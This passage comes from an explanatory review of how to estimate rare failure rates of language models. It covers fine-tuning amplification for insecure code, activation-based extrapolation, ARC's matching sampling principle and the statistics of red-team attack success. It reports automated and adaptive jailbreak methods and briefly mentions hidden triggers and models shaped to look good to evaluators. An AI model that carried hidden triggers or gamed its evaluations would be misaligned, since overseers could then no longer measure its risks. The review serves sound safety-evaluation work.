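Some paraphrases also soften the request. In one example, the original is a request for help with a credit card dispute, with the stated aim of tricking a shop into a refund. The paraphrase still makes clear that the customer is at fault but leaves out the word "trick". Part of the change may therefore come from the request being milder, although Angell and colleagues consider the paraphrases generally equivalent in meaning.

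In real use, how often people choose each wording can matter more than a precise estimate of the failure rate for any one wording. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask Phi-4 about spreading xenophobic attitudes uses the riskiest paraphrase and everyone else uses the original wording. The average failure rate is then about 1.9 in 10,000, about 200 times the estimate for the original. The forecasts for unseen queries discussed earlier depend on the same frequencies.

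### Models and prompts outside the tests

Steering requires access to a model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use this method on a proprietary model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues suggest that future search distributions might require only the model's token probabilities and the ability to write the start of its answer.

They also chose prompts that cause failures often enough to measure by direct sampling, for comparison. They used leading questions because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing sycophancy or invented facts. They propose building a model of ordinary users' prompts and estimating failure rates over that distribution, but have not done so.

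All the tests used single requests to models that don't reason before answering. Testing conversations would require a simulated user to respond to the model's answers. Each conversation's importance weight would be the product of the weights for the model's turns, so the weights could become more uneven across conversations with every reply. The estimate would also depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real ones.

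## Estimating insecure code from an amplified model

Angell and colleagues had to find a direction that would steer a model toward failure. When a developer has trained a model to stop doing something, the training provides that direction, because reversing its effect should bring the behavior back. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses this idea to estimate how often a fine-tuned model still writes insecure code.

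Their running example is Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, which they fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens in the same time whatever the input. A plain equality test can leak information about the secret through its running time, so a program that parses the code counts it as a failure. Two thousand rollouts from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures. Direct sampling takes a few hundred thousand rollouts to show whether the fine-tuning helped.

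### Reversing the fine-tuning

ALE uses the next-token probabilities of the model before fine-tuning, M, and after it, N. For a possible next token u after the text h, let

d(u | h) = log p_M(u | h) − log p_N(u | h).

This is positive for tokens that fine-tuning made less likely. The amplified model has the probabilities

log p_α(u | h) = log p_M(u | h) + α · d(u | h) − log Z_α(h),

where Z_α(h) makes them add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Higher values continue past the original, toward a model that fails more often than either.

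Suppose an answer is a single choice between a secure and an insecure function, and the odds of the insecure one are 1 to 1,000 in M and 1 to 10,000 in N. Each unit of α multiplies M's odds by ten, so they become 1 to 100 at α = 1, 1 to 10 at α = 2, and 1 to 1 at α = 3.

The amplification step comes from *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The technique exaggerates what fine-tuning changed in a model to bring out its side effects. After fine-tuning on medical advice of which 5% was bad, a small Llama model gave harmful answers to an unrelated prompt about once in 10,000 rollouts. Amplification raised this to 1 in 30. Goodfire presents the technique as a way to detect behaviors, not to measure how common they are, because the amplified rate is too high. Estimating the rate in the unamplified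 model therefore requires a way to correct for the amplification.

### A straight line in the log failure rate

In the two-function example, the failure rate nearly equals the odds while failures are rare, so its logarithm rises in a straight line with α. The line bends as the rate approaches 100%. Longer answers combine many token choices and can fail in many ways, so their line may not be straight. Reichherzer and colleagues treat the straight stretch in their data as an empirical finding.

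An earlier method, logit-path extrapolation, relies on the same pattern. It mixes a model with a less safe version of itself, such as one with the tendency to refuse removed. The evaluator labels answers at several mixing strengths, drops the strengths at which most answers fail, fits a line to the logarithms of the remaining failure rates, and extends the line to the original model. The method's developers note that it requires a second model in which the behavior is more common, and that the relationship may not be linear in other settings.

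Reichherzer and colleagues fitted a similar line for the secret-token example, using 1,024 rollouts at each of four values of α between 3.0 and 4.5. Its estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both models and required about 1/87 as many rollouts. They attributed part of this success to luck, because the line failed two steps above the fitted range.

### A slope from one batch

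ALE needs labeled answers at only one value of α, called the anchor. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers y. Differentiating this sum and dividing by P(α) gives

d log P/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] · d log p_α(y)/dα,

where the sum runs over the failing answers. The factor in brackets is the probability of answer y given that the model fails. The slope of the line is therefore the average, over failures, of how quickly each failure's own log-probability rises with α. An evaluator can estimate it from the failures in one batch.

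This rate of change, the answer's score, follows from the token probabilities that the evaluator has already computed:

G(y) = Σ_t [d(y_t | h_t) − average of d over all possible next tokens],

with the average taken under the amplified model. If ŝ is the mean score of the sampled failures and α* is the anchor, the estimated failure rate at a lower value β is

P̂(β) = P̂(α*) · exp((β − α*) · ŝ).

In the two-function example, N's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The estimate depends on how close the anchor is to the point where the line bends.

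| Anchor | Failure rate at the anchor | Slope | Estimate for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1.0% | 2.28 | 1.04 in 10,000 |
| α = 2 | 9.1% | 2.09 | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| α = 3 | 50% | 1.15 | 50 in 10,000 |

Real estimates were just as sensitive. Reichherzer and colleagues moved the anchor for 35 targets, where a target is one model on one task. When the anchor was two units below the chosen one, 29 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, compared with only 6 when it was one unit above.

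To choose the anchor without labels, ALE uses the KL divergence to measure how far the amplified model's answers have moved from M's. It converts this distance into a rough failure rate by assuming that amplification changes only how often the model fails. It then sets the anchor at the top of the last range of α over which the logarithm of this rough rate rises steadily. For the secret-token example, this gave an anchor of 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed. The rough rate affects the final estimate only through the choice of anchor.

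Extrapolating over a long distance magnifies small errors. The extrapolation covers 5.5 units, from 4.5 down to the fine-tuned model at −1, so a slope error of 0.1 changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7. If the true slope changed steadily by 0.1 per unit over that distance, the estimate would be off by a factor of 4.5. The batch can be used to estimate the curvature at the anchor but not farther down.

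One batch is still better than several smaller ones with the same total number of labels. Over 32 short-expression targets, a line fitted through four points with 256 rollouts each was off by a median factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE's single batch of 1,024.

### Reweighting the same failures

The same 1,024 rollouts also give an importance-sampling estimate, with the amplified model as the search distribution. This estimate doesn't require a straight line, and in the two-function example it works even from α = 3. But it depends on coverage, which means the amplified model has to write the kinds of failure that the target writes.

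Stronger amplification can produce more failures but a worse estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues tried reweighting from three units above the anchor. The median error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At two units, a single answer had supplied 99.1% of that target's estimate. That answer didn't appear in the batch at three units, although failures were frequent there.

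In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) found related evidence in ordinary conversations. They steered a model by combining its usual token probabilities with its probabilities under a system prompt that encourages the bad behavior. In six combinations of model and behavior, it took between 11 and 898 unsteered replies to match the score of one steered reply. The high-scoring replies that unsteered sampling eventually found were different from the steered ones, and were no more probable under steering than an earlier unsteered reply. Steering had therefore not raised the probability of all high-scoring replies equally.

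### Accuracy when coverage is known

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the estimates with direct counts for 41 targets: 29 short expressions like the secret-token comparison, and 12 whole function bodies from CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program against tests. For the function bodies, a failure is usually a program that works but fails the security test. The original model failed too often on these tasks, so they used an earlier checkpoint from a fine-tuning run as M and a later one from the same run as N.

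ALE's extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 targets (27 of the 29 expressions and 10 of the 12 function bodies). On the expressions, which usually fail in only one way, extrapolation and reweighting had nearly the same median error, about a factor of 1.35.

The function bodies can fail in several ways, and the direct counts here were large enough to measure coverage. Reichherzer and colleagues define coverage as the share of failures in the direct count whose program also appeared among the amplified failures. The last two columns divide each estimate by the direct count, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

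| Task and checkpoint | Failures per 100,000, direct count | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 12 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| YAML files, step 8 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 11 |
| YAML files, step 9 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Web tokens, step 6 | 110 | 0.61 | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| Web tokens, step 4 | 1,400 | 0.82 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| Encryption, step 7 | 390 | 0.90 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
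| Key size, step 8 | 9 | 0.94 | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| YAML files, step 6 | 430 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| Text patterns, step 10 | 19 | 0.97 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Text patterns, step 8 | 2,900 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| Key size, step 6 | 720 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| YAML files, second fine-tune, step 6 | 810 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.05 |

All seven reweighted estimates with coverage of 0.90 or more were within a factor of 1.4 of the direct count. The estimate for encryption at step 10, which had zero coverage, was about 77 times too low, and its 95% interval ran from only 0.0082 to 0.02 of the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the observed rollouts, which can't add a kind of failure that the batch lacks.

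They also tried reweighting from an amplification level chosen with a labeled pilot sample, following Angell and colleagues' selection rule. This method was the most accurate on short expressions, with a median error of 1.19, but it used about four times as many labels as ALE. On encryption at step 10, its estimate was still about 60 times too low.

The opposite error, for YAML at step 8, came from one rare failure that dominated the estimate. In a batch of 1,024, a single failure with a weight of about 1 gives an estimate of about 1 in 1,000. This is ten times the direct count, close to the factor of 11 in the table.

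Extrapolation avoided the largest errors, but some of its good results look lucky. The same line produced both encryption estimates, which were 5 times too high at step 7 but only 1.3 times too high at step 10. Between those checkpoints, the line fell by a factor of about 125, while the direct counts fell by a factor of about 33. The line started too high but was also too steep, so the two errors nearly cancelled by step 10. At its anchor, 30% of rollouts had failed, which is fairly close to where such lines bend.

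The YAML results have a different problem. The YAML fine-tuning trained the model only to choose a safe function for loading files, so reversing it should mainly bring back unsafe loading. But all 13 failures in the direct counts at steps 8 and 9 were of a different kind. These programs used the safe function and failed the security test because they didn't catch the error that a malicious file causes, so failing the test doesn't prove that they are unsafe.

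If the extrapolation mostly tracked unsafe loading, its result at step 8 was probably luck. It predicted 8.6 failures per 100,000, or about four in the 50,000 direct rollouts, but none of the failures in those rollouts involved unsafe loading. If unsafe loading occurred at the predicted rate, the chance of seeing none would be only about 1%. At step 9 the extrapolation gave about 1 in 100,000, which is eight times too low for all failures but could be right for unsafe loading.

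### What a disagreement can reveal

Extrapolation and reweighting rest on different assumptions, so a large gap between their estimates means that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Extrapolation was much closer for encryption at step 10, and reweighting was closer at step 7.

Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence, because both use the same failures. Suppose the fine-tuned model makes mistake A once in 100,000 answers and mistake B nine times in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. Amplification raises A to 10% along a perfectly straight line and leaves B unchanged. About 91% of batches of 1,024 answers then contain around 100 A's and no B. Reweighting the A's and extrapolating from them both give 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate.

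Reichherzer and colleagues derive an exact formula for the logarithm of the gap between the two estimates. It is the sum of how far the true log failure rate departs from the line, the sampling error in the weights, and an error from the estimated slope. In the example, the true rate is ten times higher than the line because B takes over at low α, and the average weight is ten times too low because B is missing. These two errors cancel, leaving no gap between the estimates. An unlucky count of failures at the anchor also leaves no gap, because the count doesn't appear in the formula and shifts both estimates equally.

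In the other 9% of batches, a B appears and the reweighted estimate rises to about 1 in 1,000, while the extrapolation barely changes. The two estimates then differ by a factor of nearly 100, and the true rate lies between them.

The table of function bodies gives a rough test of whether a gap between the two estimates is a useful warning sign. A rule that flags any result where the estimates differ by more than a factor of three would flag encryption at both checkpoints, YAML at step 8 and web tokens at step 6. These are the only targets where exactly one estimate was off by more than a factor of three. The rule would miss YAML at step 9, where extrapolation was 8 times too low and reweighting 24 times too low, because those estimates differ by a factor of only 2.9. Twelve targets are too few to recommend this threshold, and no threshold can catch a failure that both estimates leave out.

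When the estimates disagree, some direct sampling can often show which is closer. For encryption at step 10, extrapolation gave about 16 failures per 100,000 rollouts and reweighting gave about 0.16. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 25,000 direct rollouts is about 98% if the extrapolation is right and about 4% if the reweighting is right. By comparison, Reichherzer and colleagues used 175,104 rollouts to get a precise count.

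When the estimates agree, a useful check has to use different failures. Liu and colleagues' weighted-ensemble method could provide such a check because it uses no amplified model, but its efficiency gains are much smaller. On the toxic-story test described earlier, its best setting was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

### How far the results reach

The count of 37 out of 41 includes only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, so it leaves out the hardest cases to check. It also leaves out a web-address task for which ALE gave no estimate, because ALE stops if more than half of the amplified model's rollouts fail, and 698 of 1,024 did. Without that rule, extrapolation would have been 10.8 times too high at one checkpoint and 71 times too high at the other, while reweighting was nearly exact at both. Reichherzer and colleagues disclose that they added the rule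 after obtaining the direct count for this task. Counting the task as a miss at both checkpoints would lower the score to 37 of 43.

All the results come from Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The expressions were limited to 48 tokens, and typical function bodies in the comparison had between 17 and 56. Reichherzer and colleagues picked the CWEval tasks by hand, favoring those that can fail in several ways, and also used each task in the fine-tuning. They warn that the unlabeled search for an anchor may work less well on longer answers, where more can change besides the failure rate.

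ALE also needs the token probabilities of both models and a fine-tuning change that affects the failure in question. Each adapter in these tests had one narrow purpose, such as replacing one function with another. Safety training for a released chatbot changes many behaviors at once, and reversing all of it might bring back other failures more strongly than the one the evaluator wants to measure.

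## Rare outputs on random inputs, with and without search

Importance sampling and ALE both start from failures that a search has already produced. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, hope to estimate a failure's probability without an example of it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods with and without search on a task where the true probabilities could be found by brute force.

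In this task, the "failure" is harmless and occurs when a small language model picks one particular next token, such as "tree". The model uses greedy decoding, so it always picks the token with the highest logit (the raw score behind its probability), and all the randomness comes from the input. The reference distribution is a formula that draws the input's tokens independently of one another. Wu and Hilton wrote eight such formulas, which produce, for example, strings of hexadecimal characters, English words or Spanish tokens.

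The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers. Reference probabilities came from running 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion), and the target tokens were chosen from those that appeared between once in a billion and once in 100,000 inputs. Each estimation method had a computing budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that many direct samples, even the most common target tokens, at 1 in 100,000, would appear only 0.66 times on average. The reference probabilities are also rough for the rarest tokens, because a 1-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in the large sample.

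### Searching for inputs

One of the two search methods adjusts each position in the input separately. If p_i(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, the method draws from

q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) · exp(s_i(x)/T).

Here s_i(x) is a gradient-based estimate of how much putting token x at position i would raise the target token's logit. The temperature T controls how strongly the search favors tokens with high s_i(x). An input's importance weight is the product of p_i/q_i over all positions.

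This search still draws the tokens independently, so it can't favor particular combinations. Suppose the target appears only when the first two tokens are both A or both B. If the search draws A and B half the time each at both positions, half its inputs start with one A and one B, so they can't produce the target.

The other search method scores the whole input. It samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T),

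where M_t(x) is the target token's logit on input x. This has the same form as the biased distribution that Dorman and colleagues used for whole texts, and sampling from it again takes a Markov chain. At each step, the chain picks a position, uses gradients to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change.

### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton's other two methods, which they call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary random inputs and fit a distribution to its internal numbers. Neither needs an input that produces the target token.

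The simpler method records the target token's logit minus the highest logit. When this gap is zero, the target has the highest logit. The method treats the gap as normally distributed and calculates how often it would reach zero. If the average gap is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations away, and the estimate is about 1 in 3.5 million.

A normal curve that fits typical inputs may be wrong in the tail, however. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, recalls that this was the problem with the team's early attempts to model the logits. Their better method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), keeps the observed values and recombines them:

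1. Record the final layer's activations on n random inputs, and change coordinates so that no two coordinates are correlated. This is called whitening.
2. Split each activation into a part a along one direction related to the target token and a remainder b.
3. Pair every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activations.
4. Calculate the share of these pairs for which the target token would have the highest logit.

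For any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval. A program can therefore sort the a's and count those in the interval without checking every pair. With 65,536 inputs, QLD covers 2³² pairs, which equals the number of inputs in the brute-force run.

### Which method won

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

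p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss, which is a problem because the search methods often find no input that produces the rarest tokens.

The researchers therefore replaced each estimate x with a·x^c + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss. When adjusting a token's estimate, they fitted these values using only the true probabilities of the other tokens. After this adjustment, both search methods beat QLD, which beat the normal curve and direct sampling. Hilton adds that the results varied widely between input distributions.

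The adjustment turns an estimate of zero into b and removes any constant error, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get a perfect score. The results therefore show how much information each method's output contains about the true probabilities, which is a reasonable comparison, but not how close the original estimates were. An evaluator facing an unknown failure would have no true probabilities to use for the adjustment.

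In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu tested the methods without this adjustment. Their loss assigns a large but finite penalty to an estimate of zero, and a parameter α sets how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The two are penalized about equally at α = 1.5, and the loss is close to Itakura–Saito at α = 2.

They also added a method that applies multilevel splitting, the technique behind RARETRAP, to activations instead of prompts. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the whitened activations and uses the logit gap as the severity score. With α = 1.5, it beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than the new method, because QLD tends to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates more.

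So the ranking depends on which errors the evaluator most wants to avoid. It also hides large differences in error between tokens. Parulekar and Liu report a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the errors, or a factor of about 4 to 1,300, depending on the method and setting.

### What replaces coverage

The argument for estimating without search is that a search-based estimate includes only the failures the search can find. One motive for this work is that a model could have a hidden trigger that no tester can reproduce. Hilton also gives the example of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble an input into a string of bits and are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

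Suppose a model fails when the first 60 bits of its input's hash are all zero. Finding one such input would take about 10¹⁸ attempts, and gradients wouldn't help. But someone who reads the code can treat the 60 bits as fair coin flips and estimate the failure probability as 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸, without seeing a failure.

The estimate now depends on the coin-flip assumption. If someone had altered the hash function so that one input in a million gave 60 zeros, the estimate would be more than a trillion times too low. Three million direct samples would probably reveal the alteration.

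QLD makes a similar assumption, that a and b are independent. Suppose the model outputs the target token when a is unusually high and b is unusually favorable, and that each happens on 1 in 10,000 inputs. A batch of 65,536 inputs then contains six or seven of each, and the recombined pairs give an estimate of about 1 in 100 million. But if b is favorable on 1% of the inputs where a is high, the true probability is 1 in a million, a hundred times the estimate, and 94% of batches contain no input where both happen. A larger batch would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

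Whitening doesn't remove this problem, because two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still reach extreme values together. They may also never reach extreme values together, in which case QLD counts combinations that no input produces. The second error seems more common in practice, since Parulekar and Liu found that QLD overestimated most for the rarest tokens.

Their own method replaces recombination with an explicit tail distribution, but by default it also treats the coordinates as independent. They traced some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal inputs, to a mismatch between the fitted tail and the real one. The method can also err by counting extreme activations that no actual text would produce.

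A tail assumption is in some ways easier to examine than coverage. An evaluator can write it down, compare it with the activations of ordinary inputs, and test the resulting estimates on more common outputs. A researcher may also find a reason in the model's weights to expect two parts of an activation to be related or unrelated. But none of these checks measures the tail at the rarity that matters. Wu and Hilton could measure QLD's errors only because they had run 65,536 times as many inputs as the method's budget allowed.

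Activations can also guide sampling without any model of the tail. Liu and colleagues use them to sort half-written answers into bins, citing evidence that a model's internal representations can predict the safety of an answer very early. Ideally, all the partial answers in a bin have the same chance of ending in failure. If the activations predict failure poorly, those chances vary widely within a bin and the estimate becomes noisier, but it remains unbiased. This is safer than trusting a fitted tail, and they tested it on modern large models. But their method needs to generate failures, so it couldn't estimate the probability in the hash example.

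### The matching sampling principle

After these experiments, the Alignment Research Center turned to simpler networks and a more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate it at least as well. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives a precise version for the average output of a network on random inputs.

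Estimating a network's average output from N samples gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator that matches this error in about the time it takes to run N samples. The estimator gets the network's weights and an "explanation", a string of data describing the network's structure. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights, and it doesn't need to be human-readable.

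The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The center's version adds a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen contexts, since a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate can't rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. If the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that are checked, the estimate should rise only to 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give an estimate of 1. Any higher mechanistic estimate requires an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

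This strictness is supposed to help when a network has structure that the explanation can describe. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 1 in 10¹⁸, but about three million samples are enough for a rough estimate because the estimator can measure each condition separately. Those samples can't show that the conditions are independent at such low probabilities, so the evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure.

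Even if the principle is true, someone has to find the explanation. The Alignment Research Center therefore also proposes a stronger version, in which an algorithm builds the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, gives a reason for building it during training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide its structure in this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case.

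The same account acknowledges that estimators built on assumptions such as independence can perform terribly. The center conjectures that whenever such an assumption fails, there is a structural reason that an explanation could supply. The author writes that the center doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial case of using structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

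### Random networks

The center's clearest success so far concerns networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. (The lead author is Wilson Wu, while Hilton's coauthor on the earlier paper was Gabriel Wu.)

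Wu and colleagues' method starts from a normal distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's cumulants, without running any inputs through the network. These statistics begin with the averages and covariances and continue with measures of how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more of them gives a more accurate answer in wide networks but takes more computation. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

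In tests on networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. When the networks had eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output of a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold. On about the same computing budget as their method, direct sampling could draw 5,695 samples, which would almost always miss an event with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. For such events, their method's typical error was under 30%, and direct sampling would need about six million samples to do as well. The method outperformed all the alternatives tested until probabilities fell to roughly 1 in 50 million.

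The accuracy figures are averages over random draws of the weights. They support an estimate for a particular network only if its weights are typical of such draws, and training makes weights atypical. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, and they suspect that the atypical weights hurt its performance.

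### Larger models and real inputs

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to improve its methods for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). According to the contest page on AIcrowd, the existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and the ultimate goal, trained networks, is "remarkably hard". The center's *AlgZoo* offers models with fewer than 1,500 parameters for work on trained structure. Hilton said in 2025 that his team had not demonstrated the matching sampling principle in realistic transformers.

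Activation extrapolation works on trained transformers, but the tests by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu use models with at most four layers. In both, the input tokens are drawn independently and the failure is a single next token. A harmful answer has many tokens, each dependent on those before it, and a judge has to decide whether the whole answer counts as a failure. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, and they don't claim to establish anything about deployed systems.

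Real prompts raise a further problem, because nobody can write down their distribution as a formula. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes fitting a distribution to a sample of real inputs and then calculating the model's behavior over it mechanistically. The paper accepts sampling as a way to learn about inputs but not about the model, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to look good to its evaluators, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to fool them. The center has spent little time so far on how to fit the distribution. If the sample contained no requests of some rare kind, the fitted distribution could give them far too little probability, and the estimate would inherit that error even if the analysis of the model were perfect.

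## What red teaming says about failures it did not find

According to *RICoTA* (2025), Perez and colleagues automated the writing of red-team prompts in 2022 using an existing toxicity classifier. Li et al. (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, later trained models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behavior. They reported a 100% attack success rate on the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and an 85% rate of invented facts.

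Red-teaming results depend on both the attacker and the model. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino tested how strongly they could lead Qwen3.5-4B to encourage self-harm. The average score for the behavior was 51% with one search method and 100% with another, using the same computing budget.

### What an attack success rate counts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack success rate usually gives the share of goals that attackers reach, not the share of attacks that work. If D(g) is the share of goal g in the test and s_k(g) is the chance of reaching it within k tries, then

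attack success rate = Σ D(g) · s_k(g).

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which two methods scored 89% and 31% on the same model, but the first had 392 answers per request to choose from and the second had one.

They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 answers per request at high randomness. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. An earlier study of the same requests reported 31% with one answer per request and 88% with the best of 17 jailbreaks. Repetition alone came close to the best jailbreak, although the two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

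Some of the requests were not really harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities and concluded that an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case.

Judges add errors that can differ from model to model. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. But the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more failures on the other. Real judges can be worse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), an audit confirmed only 58% to 60% of the answers a judge had flagged.

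### Attackers who learn

The rate also depends on when the search stops. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each successful attack. The defender, a smaller model, trained on the attacks that succeeded. In three runs with 110,592 attacks in total, the success rates averaged 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. The median rose from about 4% in the first three rounds of attacker training to 40% in the last three, so stopping earlier would have made the defender look much safer.

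Tava also tested the attackers on 26 separate goals against a copy of the defender that never changed. Their first-try success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points during training. Defenses that pass a fixed set of tests can thus fail against attackers that adapt.

Meanwhile, the attacks became more alike. Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks with the same goal, using a model that places similar texts close together, and found that it fell by between 37% and 39%. The success rate can therefore rise while coverage shrinks, because the attacker gets no extra reward for looking for a second kind of failure once it has found one.

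*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the chance that a red team has found a jailbreak against the number of strategies tried. This curve is more informative than a single rate because it shows whether the search was still succeeding when it stopped. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* (2026) extrapolates such results from 100 samples to 1,000 tries. Like the forecasts of the worst query discussed earlier, this extrapolation is based on the kinds of attack already tried.

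With human attackers, even the amount of effort is uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that its program involved thousands of hours of red teaming, based on usage logs and the recollections of 69 participants, but warns that participants may have overstated their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use. It concludes that finding no risks doesn't imply that the risks are low.

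### Why a lower bound is easier

A search can still support a firm statement about a failure rate in one direction. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x under the reference distribution and f(x) its elicitation probability. If S is the set of failing prompts that the search found, then

failure rate = Σ p(x)f(x) over all prompts ≥ Σ p(x)f(x) over S.

No term in the sum is negative, so the prompts that the search missed can only raise the total.

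Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains models to write realistic prompts that elicit a chosen behavior, according to its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. It uses this search to calculate what it calls a propensity bound, a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, the tested model's answers show that behavior.

Adding up individual prompts usually gives a tiny number, because people rarely send exactly the same wording. A standard alternative uses a whole search distribution q. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

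log(failure rate) ≥ average over q of [log(p(x)/q(x)) + log f(x)].

The bound is useful only if q puts all its probability on prompts that can produce a failure, because any probability on a prompt with f(x) = 0 makes the right side minus infinity.

The earlier example with failures A and B shows how this differs from importance sampling. A has a probability of 1 in a million and B of 9 in a million, but the search finds almost only A. For a typical batch of failures, the formula gives a lower bound of about 1 in a million. Importance sampling gave the same number as an estimate, which was too low, but the number is correct as a lower bound because the true rate is 1 in 100,000. If a batch of 500 failures contains one B, the bound rises by less than 4%, while the importance-sampling estimate becomes about 9,000 times too high.

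An upper bound on the failure rate has to allow for every untested prompt failing. If the tested prompts account for a billionth of the reference distribution, the upper bound from the search alone is almost 100%. A tighter bound requires a further assumption, such as that the tested prompts were drawn at random from that distribution.

The lower bound applies only to the chosen reference distribution, p(x). A language model may assign a high probability to a prompt that people almost never write. If p(x) overstates how common the failing prompts are, the failure rate in real use could be below the bound. The bound can also exceed the true rate if the judge labels acceptable responses as failures.

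### Estimating what nobody has seen

Another approach is to estimate how many failures the search has yet to find. Suppose each attack produces one type of result, and type i has probability pᵢ. After n independent attacks, the chance that the team hasn't seen type i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected total probability of unseen types, called the missing mass, is therefore

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing type i exactly once is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Let f₁ be the number of types seen once. Adding these chances over all types and dividing by n gives

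average of f₁/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

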